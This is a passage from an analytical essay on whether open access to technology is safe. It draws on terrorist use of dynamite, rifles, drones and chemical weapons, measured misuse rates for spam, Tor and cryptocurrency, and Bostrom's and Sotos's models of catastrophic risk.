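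She connects this spread with the greater success of rebels, who won 34.9% of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. She adds that the rifle was not the only reason. Even this modest claim fits the dates poorly, because hardly anyone outside the Soviet army had a Kalashnikov until the late 1950s. After 1950 the European empires were also breaking up, and two superpowers were competing to arm and finance each other's enemies. These changes could have produced much of the difference even if rebels had used some other decent rifle.

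The AK-47 is an odd example for the argument about open access. Its designers worked for a state, which for years decided who could have it. Governments sent rifles to movements they expected to be useful, so they selected recipients strictly, but on political grounds unrelated to the decency of the general public. Other weapons reached armed groups in the same way, including those the IRA got from Libya. Once millions of rifles existed, their makers lost control of them, and rebels turned many against the regimes that had produced them. Cronin can reasonably say that a closed technology became an open one, but it became open through officials' decisions, so dynamite is a better comparison for a product that a company sells to everybody.

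### The Islamic State's drones

Consumer drones are closer to dynamite. Companies developed them for hobbyists, photographers and other civilians, and the Islamic State used them in Iraq and Syria without help from any government. Earlier armed groups with drones had tended to have state backing. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Emil Archambault, whose study Broekaert and Clarke summarise, found that the way the group used drones was also new. Its drones dropped explosives and flew back, whereas others had crashed theirs into the target. The group coordinated them with artillery and vehicle bombs, which drones could observe from above, and regularly used the footage in its propaganda.

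In one 24-hour period in 2017, the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions and almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving. The soldiers could only shoot at the drones with rifles and machine guns, which was highly ineffective. This supports Cronin's claims that ordinary products can surprise a professional army and that insurgents have usually adapted common technology rather than using the most advanced.

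But the Islamic State had resources that most drone buyers lack. It governed territory, attracted recruits from many countries and had engineers who could spend months improving a design. It used commercial drones alongside ones it had built itself. Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases in how violent groups adopt a technology: clumsy experiments, gradual improvement, a breakthrough, and a contest with the governments trying to stop them. Most people who might want to misuse a drone could not get through the second phase. The manufacturer had done the difficult part by making a small aircraft that flies steadily, but turning it into an effective weapon still took an organisation.

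### What they mostly left alone

Historians find that modern terrorists use almost nothing but guns and bombs, both old technologies, as Koehler-Derrick and Milton note. Terrorists could in principle have adopted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which have worried people for decades, partly because much of the underlying science is in textbooks. In *Pick Your POICN*, Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced a database of every case they could confirm in which a non-state group or individual was involved with such weapons for ideological ends. It contains 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents pursue these weapons, counts only 224 of the 517 as actual uses, an average of eight a year worldwide. The Global Terrorism Database, which records terrorist attacks of every kind, contains well over 100,000 attacks for the same period. An updated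 count by Binder (2025) reached 593 events by the end of 2024.

These are very small numbers, but we can't infer the reasons from them. Some groups may never have wanted such weapons, and others wanted them but failed or were caught early. Al-Qaeda, for example, invested significant resources in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s. It may have developed some workable chemical devices, but Glazzard and colleagues say it has yet to show a serious operational capability.

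The main exception is chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. The Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq used it in bombings in 2007, and the Islamic State later carried out many chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism*. This fits violent groups' general preference for materials already at hand.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway, is the most instructive case because it had most of the resources that other groups lack. It had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories, and graduates in chemistry, biology and medicine from good universities. The Japanese police were also slow to investigate it because it was a registered religious organisation. It spent several years trying to make biological weapons and released what it made in and around Tokyo several times,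 with no confirmed victims. It also spent heavily on a plant meant to produce nerve gas by the ton, but the plant never did. Even when it tried to manufacture a version of the Kalashnikov, it had finished almost no rifles by the time the police raided it in 1995.

The Aum Shinrikyo sect made nerve gas and used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway the next year. The attacks also injured thousands. But the programme killed few people relative to what the sect had invested in it. In 2004, a much smaller group of jihadists killed over 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid with a commercial explosive from a mine. A violent group choosing between the two methods on effectiveness would clearly have chosen the explosive.

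Terrorists have also neglected cyberattacks. Barack Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch them, but Glazzard and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that nobody could yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. This is more surprising than the rarity of chemical weapons, since computers are cheap and many people know how to break into them. Criminals and states do launch cyberattacks, so this is evidence about only one kind of malicious user. Terrorists may find that explosions frighten people more than crashed servers do, whereas criminals can make money by selling stolen data or demanding a ransom.

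### Why open knowledge goes unused

In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt offered a sociological explanation for this neglect. They said that the people who join terrorist groups seldom have the engineering skill. This was part of their explanation of why they leaned towards developing general AI in the open, but they did not rely on it heavily. They said that nobody really understands how open technical knowledge spreads and gets used, that they could not estimate how strong the effect is, and that we don't know how safe we are even now.

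The obstacle for violent groups is partly who joins and partly what happens to skilled people after they join. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists and the Islamic State had capable engineers, so violent groups and people with technical skills overlap more than Goertzel and Pitt implied. But these groups lacked practical experience with the particular weapon and the conditions for gaining that experience. A secret programme can't consult outside experts or publish its mistakes, and a follower who reports bad news to a guru takes a risk. The most technically skilled members may also be killed, as they were at Mosul.

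Dynamite, the Kalashnikov and the consumer drone spread among violent groups partly because they were finished products. Nobel had already made nitroglycerine safer to handle, so a buyer of dynamite did not have to understand its chemistry. A textbook or a scientific paper leaves nearly all the work to the reader, which helps to explain why violent groups have neglected dangerous knowledge. That neglect is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if anyone could obtain a dangerous product that worked.

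If an AI model mainly explains what is already in textbooks, violent groups' past neglect of such knowledge is some comfort. If it can do the engineering, or guide an inexperienced person past each failure, it is more like a finished product. Glazzard and colleagues thought that creating a new chemical or biological weapon would probably still take a great deal of skill. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools, with cumulative rather than revolutionary effects. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, are more concerned. They warn against exaggerating the threat, but think that technologies which make such weapons easier to acquire could sustain or even increase it.

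### What two successful cases can prove

Deborah Avant, a political scientist, appreciated Cronin's historical cases but found her theory less persuasive. She objected in Law and colleagues that almost all the traits on Cronin's list also make a technology useful for good purposes. A cheap, simple, portable tool with many uses will appeal to climate activists and small businesses as well as to bombers, and even umbrellas and bicycles have most of the traits. This is a serious problem because the list is supposed to predict which technologies violent people will take up, but it may only predict which ones will be popular. Glazzard and colleagues add that nobody has tested the list.

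Avant also asked why *Power to the People* concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov, the only historical technologies with chapters of their own. Cronin replied that she wanted to know how two outstanding technologies came to influence political violence so much when others, some technically better, did not. She said she had not designed the book as a "randomized examination of all lethal technologies". She pointed out that she does discuss other firearms and explains why guncotton, ballistite and gelignite did not catch on among violent groups as dynamite had. She thought that studying these in as much depth would not tell us much about how technology spreads to such groups.

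That is a fair defence of Cronin's book. Studying the technologies that violent groups adopted can show how those technologies spread, but not how often such groups adopt an accessible technology. Suppose that 200 technologies became cheap and publicly available over the past 150 years and that violent groups made important use of five. A historian who studied only those five would find that all of them were accessible and easy to use, and might conclude that terrorists usually take up such technologies, even if the other 195 were just as accessible. Cronin's comparison with rival explosives helps a little because it includes failures, but it only explains why bombers preferred one explosive to another.

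Data on attacks have the same gap, because they can't include a technology that nobody misused. Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, drew a random sample of incidents from a terrorism database rather than picking famous cases. They found large differences in how groups used various weapons and in how versatile each weapon was. Their sample is better evidence than Cronin's about what terrorists typically use, but it still contains only attacks.

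Starting with dynamite can also distort the history of violence. Randall Law, a historian of terrorism who praised the book warmly, regretted that Cronin used a standard scheme of four waves of terrorism, beginning with the anarchists. The scheme leaves out what he calls the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, by the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials in the American South. They didn't need new technology to kill, and mostly used guns, ropes and fire. They could do so for decades because local officials protected or joined them.

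More recent attacks are hard to count as evidence for or against Cronin's theory. The man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had filmed the area with smart glasses and rented the electric truck through an app. Broekaert and Clarke cite these choices as an example of what the theory can explain, and they fit Cronin's description of cheap consumer technologies used together in unexpected ways. But he could have scouted the street on foot, and the truck caused the deaths, not the glasses or the app.

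To measure how often the spread of a technology leads to violent misuse, researchers would have to list technologies that became widely available, without first looking at what violent groups did with them, and then check each one. The list would have to include parking timers and sewing machines as well as explosives. Researchers would struggle to agree on what counts as a separate technology and how much misuse is enough, and none of Cronin's reviewers mentions such a study. Her cases do establish that a product made for peaceful purposes, with overwhelmingly peaceful customers, can change political violence across much of the world, so having mostly peaceful users does not make a technology safe.

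## How much use of open technologies is harmful

Bombers were a tiny minority of the people who bought dynamite, but nobody recorded what each stick was used for, so we can't say what fraction of its uses were harmful. Computer networks leave better records. Researchers have measured the harmful use of email, the Tor anonymity network and cryptocurrencies. We can use their results to test the third premise, that most uses of an open technology are good, though the answer depends heavily on what the researchers count.

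A small share of a technology's users can account for a large share of its use. In a hypothetical email service with one million accounts, spammers own 5,000 and send 400 messages a day from each, or 2 million in total. The other 995,000 accounts each send two messages a day, or 1.99 million in total. Slightly over half of all messages are therefore spam, although spammers own only 0.5% of the accounts.

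More generally, suppose that a fraction *p* of users are malicious, that each is *r* times as active as an ordinary user, and that everything they do with the technology is harmful. The use share is then *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). In the example, *p* is 0.005 and *r* is 200. If *p* is small, the use share reaches a half when *r* is about 1/*p*. If one user in a million is malicious, each malicious user would have to be about a million times as active as an ordinary user to reach that share, which would be impossible by hand but might be possible with a program.

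A group's share of the harm also depends on how much harm each of its messages does. Suppose that 4,950 of the spammers advertise pills, and that every spam message wastes one cent's worth of the recipient's time. The other 50 run a fraud that takes $5,000 from one recipient in a thousand. Their 20,000 messages cause losses of about $100,000 a day, while the pill advertisements cost recipients about $20,000 a day. The fraudsters are 0.005% of users and send 0.5% of messages, but they cause over 80% of the harm.

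### Spam

Real email is close to the example. The security company Kaspersky has classed roughly 45% to 50% of the world's email as spam every year since 2020. In the late 2000s, most estimates were above 80%. These figures are for email sent, and filters stop most spam before anyone reads it.

The best evidence of how concentrated spam sending was comes from the shutdown of McColo, a small hosting company in California. Two internet providers cut it off in November 2008 after the journalist Brian Krebs asked them about its customers, and spam fell by roughly two-thirds worldwide almost at once. Several gangs had rented McColo's servers to control botnets, networks of infected computers that send messages without their owners' knowledge. The fall shows that most spam depended on one company's machines, but not how many people were renting them. The gangs found new hosts within months. Spamhaus,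 an organisation that compiles lists of spammers, long attributed about 80% of the spam in North America and Europe to between 100 and 200 operations. This was its investigators' own estimate, but the effect of the McColo shutdown makes it believable.

Botnets also make it hard to say who the users are. Rustock, a botnet that Microsoft shut down with a court order in 2011, had infected about a million computers and was for a time the largest source of spam. Counting each infected computer as a spammer would have given a total of about a million, though nearly all of the computers belonged to innocent people.

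The number of harmful messages is a poor guide to the damage they do. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to pay a false invoice. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints of this fraud in 2024, with reported losses of nearly $2.8 billion, or about $130,000 per complaint. A fraudster may need only a few messages to defraud a company, so this fraud hardly affects the percentage of email that is spam.

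If we count messages, the third premise is barely true of email today, and it was false in 2008. But most spam was only a nuisance, so hardly anyone in 2008 thought the world would be better off without email.

### Tor

Tor sends a user's traffic through several relays, mostly run by volunteers, so that no one running a single relay can see both who the user is and which site they are visiting. People can use it to browse the ordinary web or to visit onion services (also called hidden services), sites that only Tor users can reach and whose location Tor conceals. Tor is about as close as a real technology comes to the imaginary untraceable tool that mainly attracts people with something to hide.

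Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, collected data from some of the entry relays that connect users to Tor. An entry relay receives a user's internet address, which usually reveals their country, but not the name of the site they want to visit. The researchers therefore separated people going to onion services from people going to the ordinary web, and treated those going to onion services as probable illicit users. According to Inverse, the sample covered about 1% of Tor users between December 2018 and August 2019.

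On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor users went to onion services. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. The figure was 7.8% in countries it classes as free, 6.7% in partly free countries and 4.8% in those that are not free. One likely reason is that people under repressive governments need Tor more for ordinary browsing. Lindner writes in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, a post about the study, that a greater share of users in Iran, Russia and China visit the ordinary web, where Tor lets them read news largely free of surveillance.

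A simple average over countries can differ from the worldwide share because it gives Liechtenstein and New Zealand as much weight as the United States. Both have few Tor users, but an unusually high percentage of them visit onion services. The percentage of users who visited onion services differed by only three points between free and unfree countries, and was under 10% in both.

Visiting an onion service is only a rough sign of bad intent. Collier points out in *The Secret History of Tor* that the BBC and Facebook both run onion versions of their sites for people in authoritarian countries. But people can also use Tor to harass somebody or break into a computer on the ordinary web, and the study would count them among the harmless majority. There is a little evidence about what that majority does. Wikipedia blocks editing through Tor to prevent abuse, but NYU Tandon's *Tor users* reports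 research showing that Tor users' contributions were just as valuable as those of other groups of editors. However, people who edit an encyclopaedia are hardly typical of Tor users.

Other researchers have counted sites instead of people, with very different results. In *Snorkeling in dark waters*, Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil (2025) used a program that followed links between onion sites and reached 24,911 of them. A second program sorted the English ones by topic. About 74% of all the sites appeared to be related to cybercrime. But most were copies of other sites, and without the copies the figure fell to 38%. Sites selling stolen credit cards, forged documents and the like accounted for much of the difference, with 866 originals and nearly 14,000 copies. Drug sites had fewer copies than originals.

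Even 38% is hard to interpret. The researchers were looking for criminal sites, so they started with search terms from underground forums, such as "drugs", "hacking" and "carding" (trading in stolen card details). Their cybercrime total includes 223 login pages and sites that the authorities had closed, and without these it would be about 33%. They had also dropped political and personal pages from the sorting program's training data, so the program had to put any such site in another category. However, the total leaves out some criminal sites that were classed as pornography or general markets, and the team reported to the police well over a hundred sites that apparently offered child abuse material.

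Counting sites also gives an unvisited site the same weight as a popular one, while counting visits can give too much weight to a few users. SC Media reported a dispute over research that attributed 80% of dark-web traffic to child abuse sites. The researchers had counted requests to Tor's directory, which a user's software consults to find an onion service. Nick Mathewson, one of Tor's creators, replied that somebody who spends hours at one site makes about one request, while somebody who spends a second at each of 100 sites makes about 100. A small number of obsessive users could therefore produce most of the requests. The 80% figure also covers only traffic to onion services. In *Some statistics about onions*, the Tor Project, which develops the software, estimated from a small sample that these services carried about 3.4% of all Tor traffic.

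The criticism is sound about the number of people, but it doesn't address what happens to children. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (Nurmi, Paju and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in samples taken from 2018 to 2023, about one-fifth of unique onion sites shared child sexual abuse material. It also reports that users explicitly looked for this material in 11.1% of 110 million sessions on Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites. If those sessions were typical of everyone who visits onion services, which nobody has shown, the people looking for it would be less than 1% of Tor users on an average day. A share that small would be reassuring for most kinds of misuse, but not for this one, because in an earlier survey that the paper cites, 42% of 1,546 people who had searched for this material said they had afterwards tried to contact children online.

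### Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies

Bitcoin's blockchain is a public record of every payment, listed under addresses instead of names. In *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) used this record to estimate how much of the currency's use was illegal between January 2009 and April 2017. They first grouped addresses by owner. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, and another draws on B and C, the same person must control all three. This produced about 106 million users, which is probably too many because the method often fails to connect all of one person's addresses.

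They then looked for users with known links to crime. Police had seized bitcoin from 1,016 of them, another 448 had posted addresses on darknet forums, and about six million had sent money to or received it from illegal online markets. Together they were 5.9% of users but took part in 32% of transactions. On average, they made nearly eight times as many transactions as other users, although this figure includes the markets' own busy accounts.

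Many illegal users had presumably escaped notice, so Foley and colleagues estimated their number in two ways. The first method put the known illegal users in one group and everyone else in another, moved anyone who traded disproportionately with the opposite group, and repeated this until nobody moved. The second used a statistical model of how illegal users behave, allowing for some being more likely than others to be detected. Combining the two, they estimated that 26% of users were mainly engaged in illegal activity, and that these users accounted for 46% of transactions but only 23% of the money. Drug buyers make many small payments, while an investor may make one large one.

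Companies that trace cryptocurrency for governments and banks publish much lower figures. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) puts the illicit share at 0.14% for 2024, and TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives two figures for 2025.

| Estimate | Period and currencies | What counts as illicit | Total for comparison | Illicit share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | Bitcoin, 2009 to April 2017 | Payments by known and estimated illegal users | Bitcoin payments, without currency exchange or amounts under $1 | 23% |
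| Chainalysis | Many currencies, 2024 | Money reaching addresses with known links to crime | All transaction volume | 0.14% |
| TRM Labs | Many currencies, 2025 | Hacks and money reaching addresses with known links to crime | Volume involving known services and wallets | 1.2% |
| TRM Labs | Many currencies, 2025 | The same | Money leaving exchanges and similar services | 2.7% |

The highest share in the table is more than 160 times the lowest, but the estimated amounts of illegal money are much closer. Foley and colleagues estimated about $76 billion a year as of April 2017. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports that Chainalysis now estimates $57.2 billion for 2024 and at least $154 billion for 2025. The shares therefore differ mostly because the illegal money is divided by different totals. The academic study covered about $1.9 trillion in Bitcoin payments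 over eight years, whereas the Chainalysis figures imply a total of about $29 trillion for 2024 alone.

Much of that total isn't ordinary payment. TRM Labs explains that automated trading, transfers inside exchanges and the same funds moving repeatedly can greatly inflate the volume without any new money entering the system. Foley and colleagues removed 88 million exchange transactions for a similar reason. The choice of total also affects trends. In the 2025 report, the illicit share fell from 0.61% in 2023 to 0.14% in 2024, mainly because the total had grown almost fourfold. The illicit sum fell only from $46.1 billion to $40.9 billion.

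The estimates also depend, to a lesser extent, on what the researchers counted. If Foley and colleagues had included only the illegal users they could identify, illegal users' share of the money would have been 13% instead of 23%. Their method also treats concealment as a sign of crime, because they thought legal users had little reason to pay for services that disguise where coins came from. But some law-abiding people use such services for privacy, for example to keep every shop they pay from seeing their savings.

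The harmful share also depends on the period studied. Foley and colleagues found that the illegal share of Bitcoin activity was already falling after 2016, as speculators arrived and harder-to-trace currencies appeared. BeInCrypto reported from the Chainalysis data that Bitcoin made up only about 7% of illicit volume by 2025, down from roughly 70% in 2020, while stablecoins, which track an ordinary currency such as the dollar, made up 84%. The offenders have also changed, from mostly people buying drugs in the academic study to mostly states and large organisations in the recent figures. Garcia (2026), in *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto*, reports that the sums going to sanctioned entities rose by 694% in a year.

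Transparency International U.S. (2026) is right that no single estimate measures the scale precisely, but some are better for a given purpose. The 2019 study is the best guide to what people bought with Bitcoin in its early years, when illegal trade was one of its few practical uses. For the present market, the 1.2% from TRM Labs is more informative than 0.14% because its total excludes more of the meaningless transfers. By either figure, the third premise was much closer to failing in 2013 than it is now, and this changed because many new users arrived rather than because earlier users became more moral.

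### Illegal uses that may be harmless

All these studies of Tor and cryptocurrency measure illegality, or something associated with it, instead of harm. A dissident who reads a banned newspaper through Tor may be breaking the law. If Jardine and colleagues had classified people by the laws of their own countries, they might have found the highest illicit share in the least free countries, where reading the news can be an offence. Their measure, the use of onion services, avoids this problem but groups different offences together. Lindner says he is not very concerned about adults buying marijuana on an online market, but he is concerned about sales of weapons, malware, hard drugs and child abuse material.

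The same problem affects the sums of money. Of the $158 billion that TRM Labs counted as illicit in 2025, $93 billion went to sanctioned entities and jurisdictions, mostly through a token tied to the Russian rouble. TRM Labs cautions that not all of the token's volume was sanctions evasion. Leaving out sanctions would reduce the illicit share from 1.2% to about 0.5%. That would exclude too much, since some of the money may help to pay for a war, but the harmful share could well lie between the two figures.

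Changes in the law can also change the figure, even if nobody behaves differently. Part of the rise in 2025 came from governments adding large organisations to their sanctions lists. In March of that year, the American authorities took Tornado Cash, a service for disguising the origin of cryptocurrency, off theirs. Some harmful acts are also legal, and making sexual deepfakes of adults was legal in many countries until recently. Illegality is a reasonable measure of harm for fraud, theft and child abuse, where almost everyone agrees with the law, but a poor one for politics, drugs and sanctions.

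### Misuse that nobody counts

All these figures are too low because some misuse is hidden, as the companies that trace cryptocurrency acknowledge. Chainalysis first estimated illicit transactions for 2023 at $24.2 billion, then raised the estimate to $46.1 billion a year later because it had identified more criminals' addresses. It has since raised its total for 2024 from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. TRM Labs also leaves out money from crimes committed in ordinary currency and later converted to cryptocurrency, which it says is difficult to identify from the blockchain alone. A drug dealer who takes cash and then buys a stablecoin may therefore be missing from the figures.

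Still, hidden misuse is very unlikely to overturn the premise for cryptocurrency. For half of the volume to be illicit, the TRM Labs figure would have to be too low by a factor of about 40, and revisions so far have at most roughly doubled the totals. We can be less confident about Tor, because over 90% of users went to the ordinary web, and the researchers had no information about what they did there. Good uses also go uncounted because they leave as little trace as careful crime does, such as when a source contacts a newspaper safely or a woman looks up a shelter without her husband finding out.

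The premise is also that most uses are good, which is a stronger claim than that few are harmful. Most cryptocurrency that isn't illicit moves between traders, many of whom use automated programs, and it is hard to say that the world benefits much from an additional trade. These measurements therefore support a weaker premise, that most uses of an established technology do no serious harm. Even this can fail when a few people automate their activity, as happened with email. We can also learn little from a low share of harmful uses when a technology's rarest uses could be catastrophic.

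## When a few harmful users outweigh many good ones

The fourth premise of the argument for open access is that a technology's bad uses do much less harm than its other uses do good. Whether this is true depends on the worst thing anyone can do with the technology as well as on what the average user does.

Suppose a billion people use a medical tool that prevents 100,000 deaths a year, and on average one user a year commits the worst act the tool makes possible. If that act kills 80 people, the tool prevents over a thousand deaths for each one it contributes to. If the users are just as decent but the worst act is an epidemic that kills ten million, the tool contributes to a hundred deaths for each one it prevents.

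### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

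Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many mainly want things like money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

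Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have got out eventually. He expects that hundreds of people would then each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity.

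He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no data for this estimate, and it may be much too high, since very few people have ever tried to kill on an apocalyptic scale. But a rate a hundred times lower would still leave about 80 people, any one of whom could do so with a sufficiently powerful weapon.

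A technology can be this dangerous without being very easy to use. Bostrom considers what a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If they could make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if they could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

Improving people's morals would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such technologies to cause mass destruction, would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. We don't know how destructive a new technology will be, so we don't know whether civilisation could survive one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if the number it can survive lies between the new total and the old one. If the possibilities span six powers of ten,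 a factor of two covers about 5% of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Ordinary people could also devastate civilisation without wanting to. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that burning fossil fuels would warm the world by 15 or 20°C. No single driver or factory owner would do noticeable damage, but each would save money by continuing to burn them. He suspects that half of the world's population would take a collectively ruinous action even if it saved them less than 1% of their annual income. This is a guess, but it is compatible with the honesty of the people who reported lost wallets, because they knew the name of the person they would be wronging.

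Bostrom concludes that general protection would require policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who prepares mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He accepts that it could help a tyranny entrench itself, and he doesn't judge whether the system would be worth that danger. In an earlier talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom applied a simpler version of the hypothesis to AI. He recommended openness for the time being, but wanted developers to gain the ability to withhold their research later, until they could share it safely.

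### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose that *N* people are able to commit a catastrophic act, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − *p*. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them does is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance *P* of at least one catastrophic act is therefore

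*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table shows the results when *p* is one in 100 million, which is thousands of times lower than the rate at which people commit murder.

| Capable people | Chance of at least one act in a year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 69 years |
| 10 million | 10% | 7 years |
| 100 million | 63% | 8 months |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | 25 days |

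The people in the bottom row are exactly as good as those in the top row. If *N* grows a thousandfold, *p* has to fall by a factor of a thousand to keep the risk the same. It is hard to think of a moral reform that would achieve this.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many of its members could end it. To estimate *N* roughly, he counted the people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were about 1.5 million, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five. He thought a few new discoveries could give 10,000 people the necessary ability. If *p* were one in ten million, the chance of catastrophe would then reach 1% after about ten years. He also imagined hospitals employing a million people to design viruses that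 treat individual patients' cancers. Keeping the risk to 1% over ten years would then require a *p* below one in a billion, which he thought might be impossible given human nature.

These results depend on uncertain estimates. Having written five articles on genetics doesn't make someone able to end civilisation, and Sotos admits that far fewer people engineer organisms. Nobody can measure how often people would commit such an act, because nobody has yet been able to. For most technologies *N* is zero, because they couldn't cause a catastrophe on this scale. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *N* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

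The formula also assumes that people act independently, although attackers often copy each other. With 100 million capable people and the same *p*, there would be one catastrophic act a year on average. If attacks always came in waves of ten, there would be one wave every ten years on average, and the chance of an attack in any given year would fall from 63% to under 10%. Each wave would be ten times as bad, but that wouldn't matter if a single attack were enough to destroy civilisation. Imitation therefore lowers the risk from the most powerful weapons if the average *p* stays the same. But *p* may rise, because the first successful attack would probably give other people the idea, as the early dynamite bombings did.

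People also differ in how dangerous they are, and Sotos points out that if *p* varies between people, the risk is higher than the formula gives for the average. In an extreme case, where one of a million people is certain to act and the others never would, the formula gives 63% but the true risk is 100%. When every *p* is tiny, this error is negligible, and it matters much more who becomes capable. If the ability takes years of training in laboratories that screen their staff, the capable people may be far safer than the general public, but if anyone can acquire it in an afternoon, they will include people who sought it out in order to kill. So far, the people most willing to commit mass murder have usually lacked the practical skill.

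Multiplying *p* by the fraction of attempts that get through accounts for defence. With a billion capable people, stopping 99% of attempts would reduce the annual risk to about 10%, and reducing it to 1% would require stopping 99.9%. How feasible it is to stop that many depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how much harm a capability lets attackers do compared with how much it lets defenders prevent.

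Finally, the number of capable people (*N*) may grow as techniques become cheaper and more people learn them. In Sotos' model, growth of 1% a year cuts a civilisation's median survival time of 600 years to about 190.

### Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk

The same arithmetic applies to people who want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. The action would do harm, but each member estimates its value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, each member has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. The chance that at least one member acts is then about 50% in a group of four and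 about 97% in a group of twenty.

In this model, nobody is malicious and the group judges correctly on average, but the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Sincere mistakes are presumably far more common than a wish to destroy civilisation, so a disaster may take only a handful of capable people rather than millions.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt and to be reminded of home. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't, and Austin's went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In another example, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how the hydrogen bomb worked and published it in the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew. The staff believed that secrecy was keeping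 nuclear policy out of public control. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. The simplest way to apply it is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but this doesn't work if the information is itself the danger. A person can also reason that their decision will matter only if everybody else has decided against acting, and so require a higher estimate of the benefit before going ahead. In one version of the model, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation above zero for two people and a full one for four. Otherwise, people can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, by following existing laws or holding a vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974,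 when they suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues had largely conceded this, though they suspected that people remember successful defiance better than failed defiance. They also suggested that scholars used to be too deferential and may have benefited from a push towards acting alone.

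The examples damage the theory less than they seem to. The model describes people who share aims but disagree about how to achieve them, and slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims. Petrov helped prevent an irreversible act. The post's better argument is that altruists acting alone play only a minor part in dangerous fields such as weapons technology, where people already understand the potential harm. But the staff of *The Progressive* published an article about the hydrogen bomb even though they understood the bomb's danger.

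In many fields, institutions already correct for the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where nobody has set up later checks.

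### What eighty quiet years can show

In the roughly 80 years that nuclear weapons have existed, nobody has devastated civilisation with them or with anything else. This is some evidence that the risk is low, though it is weaker than it seems.

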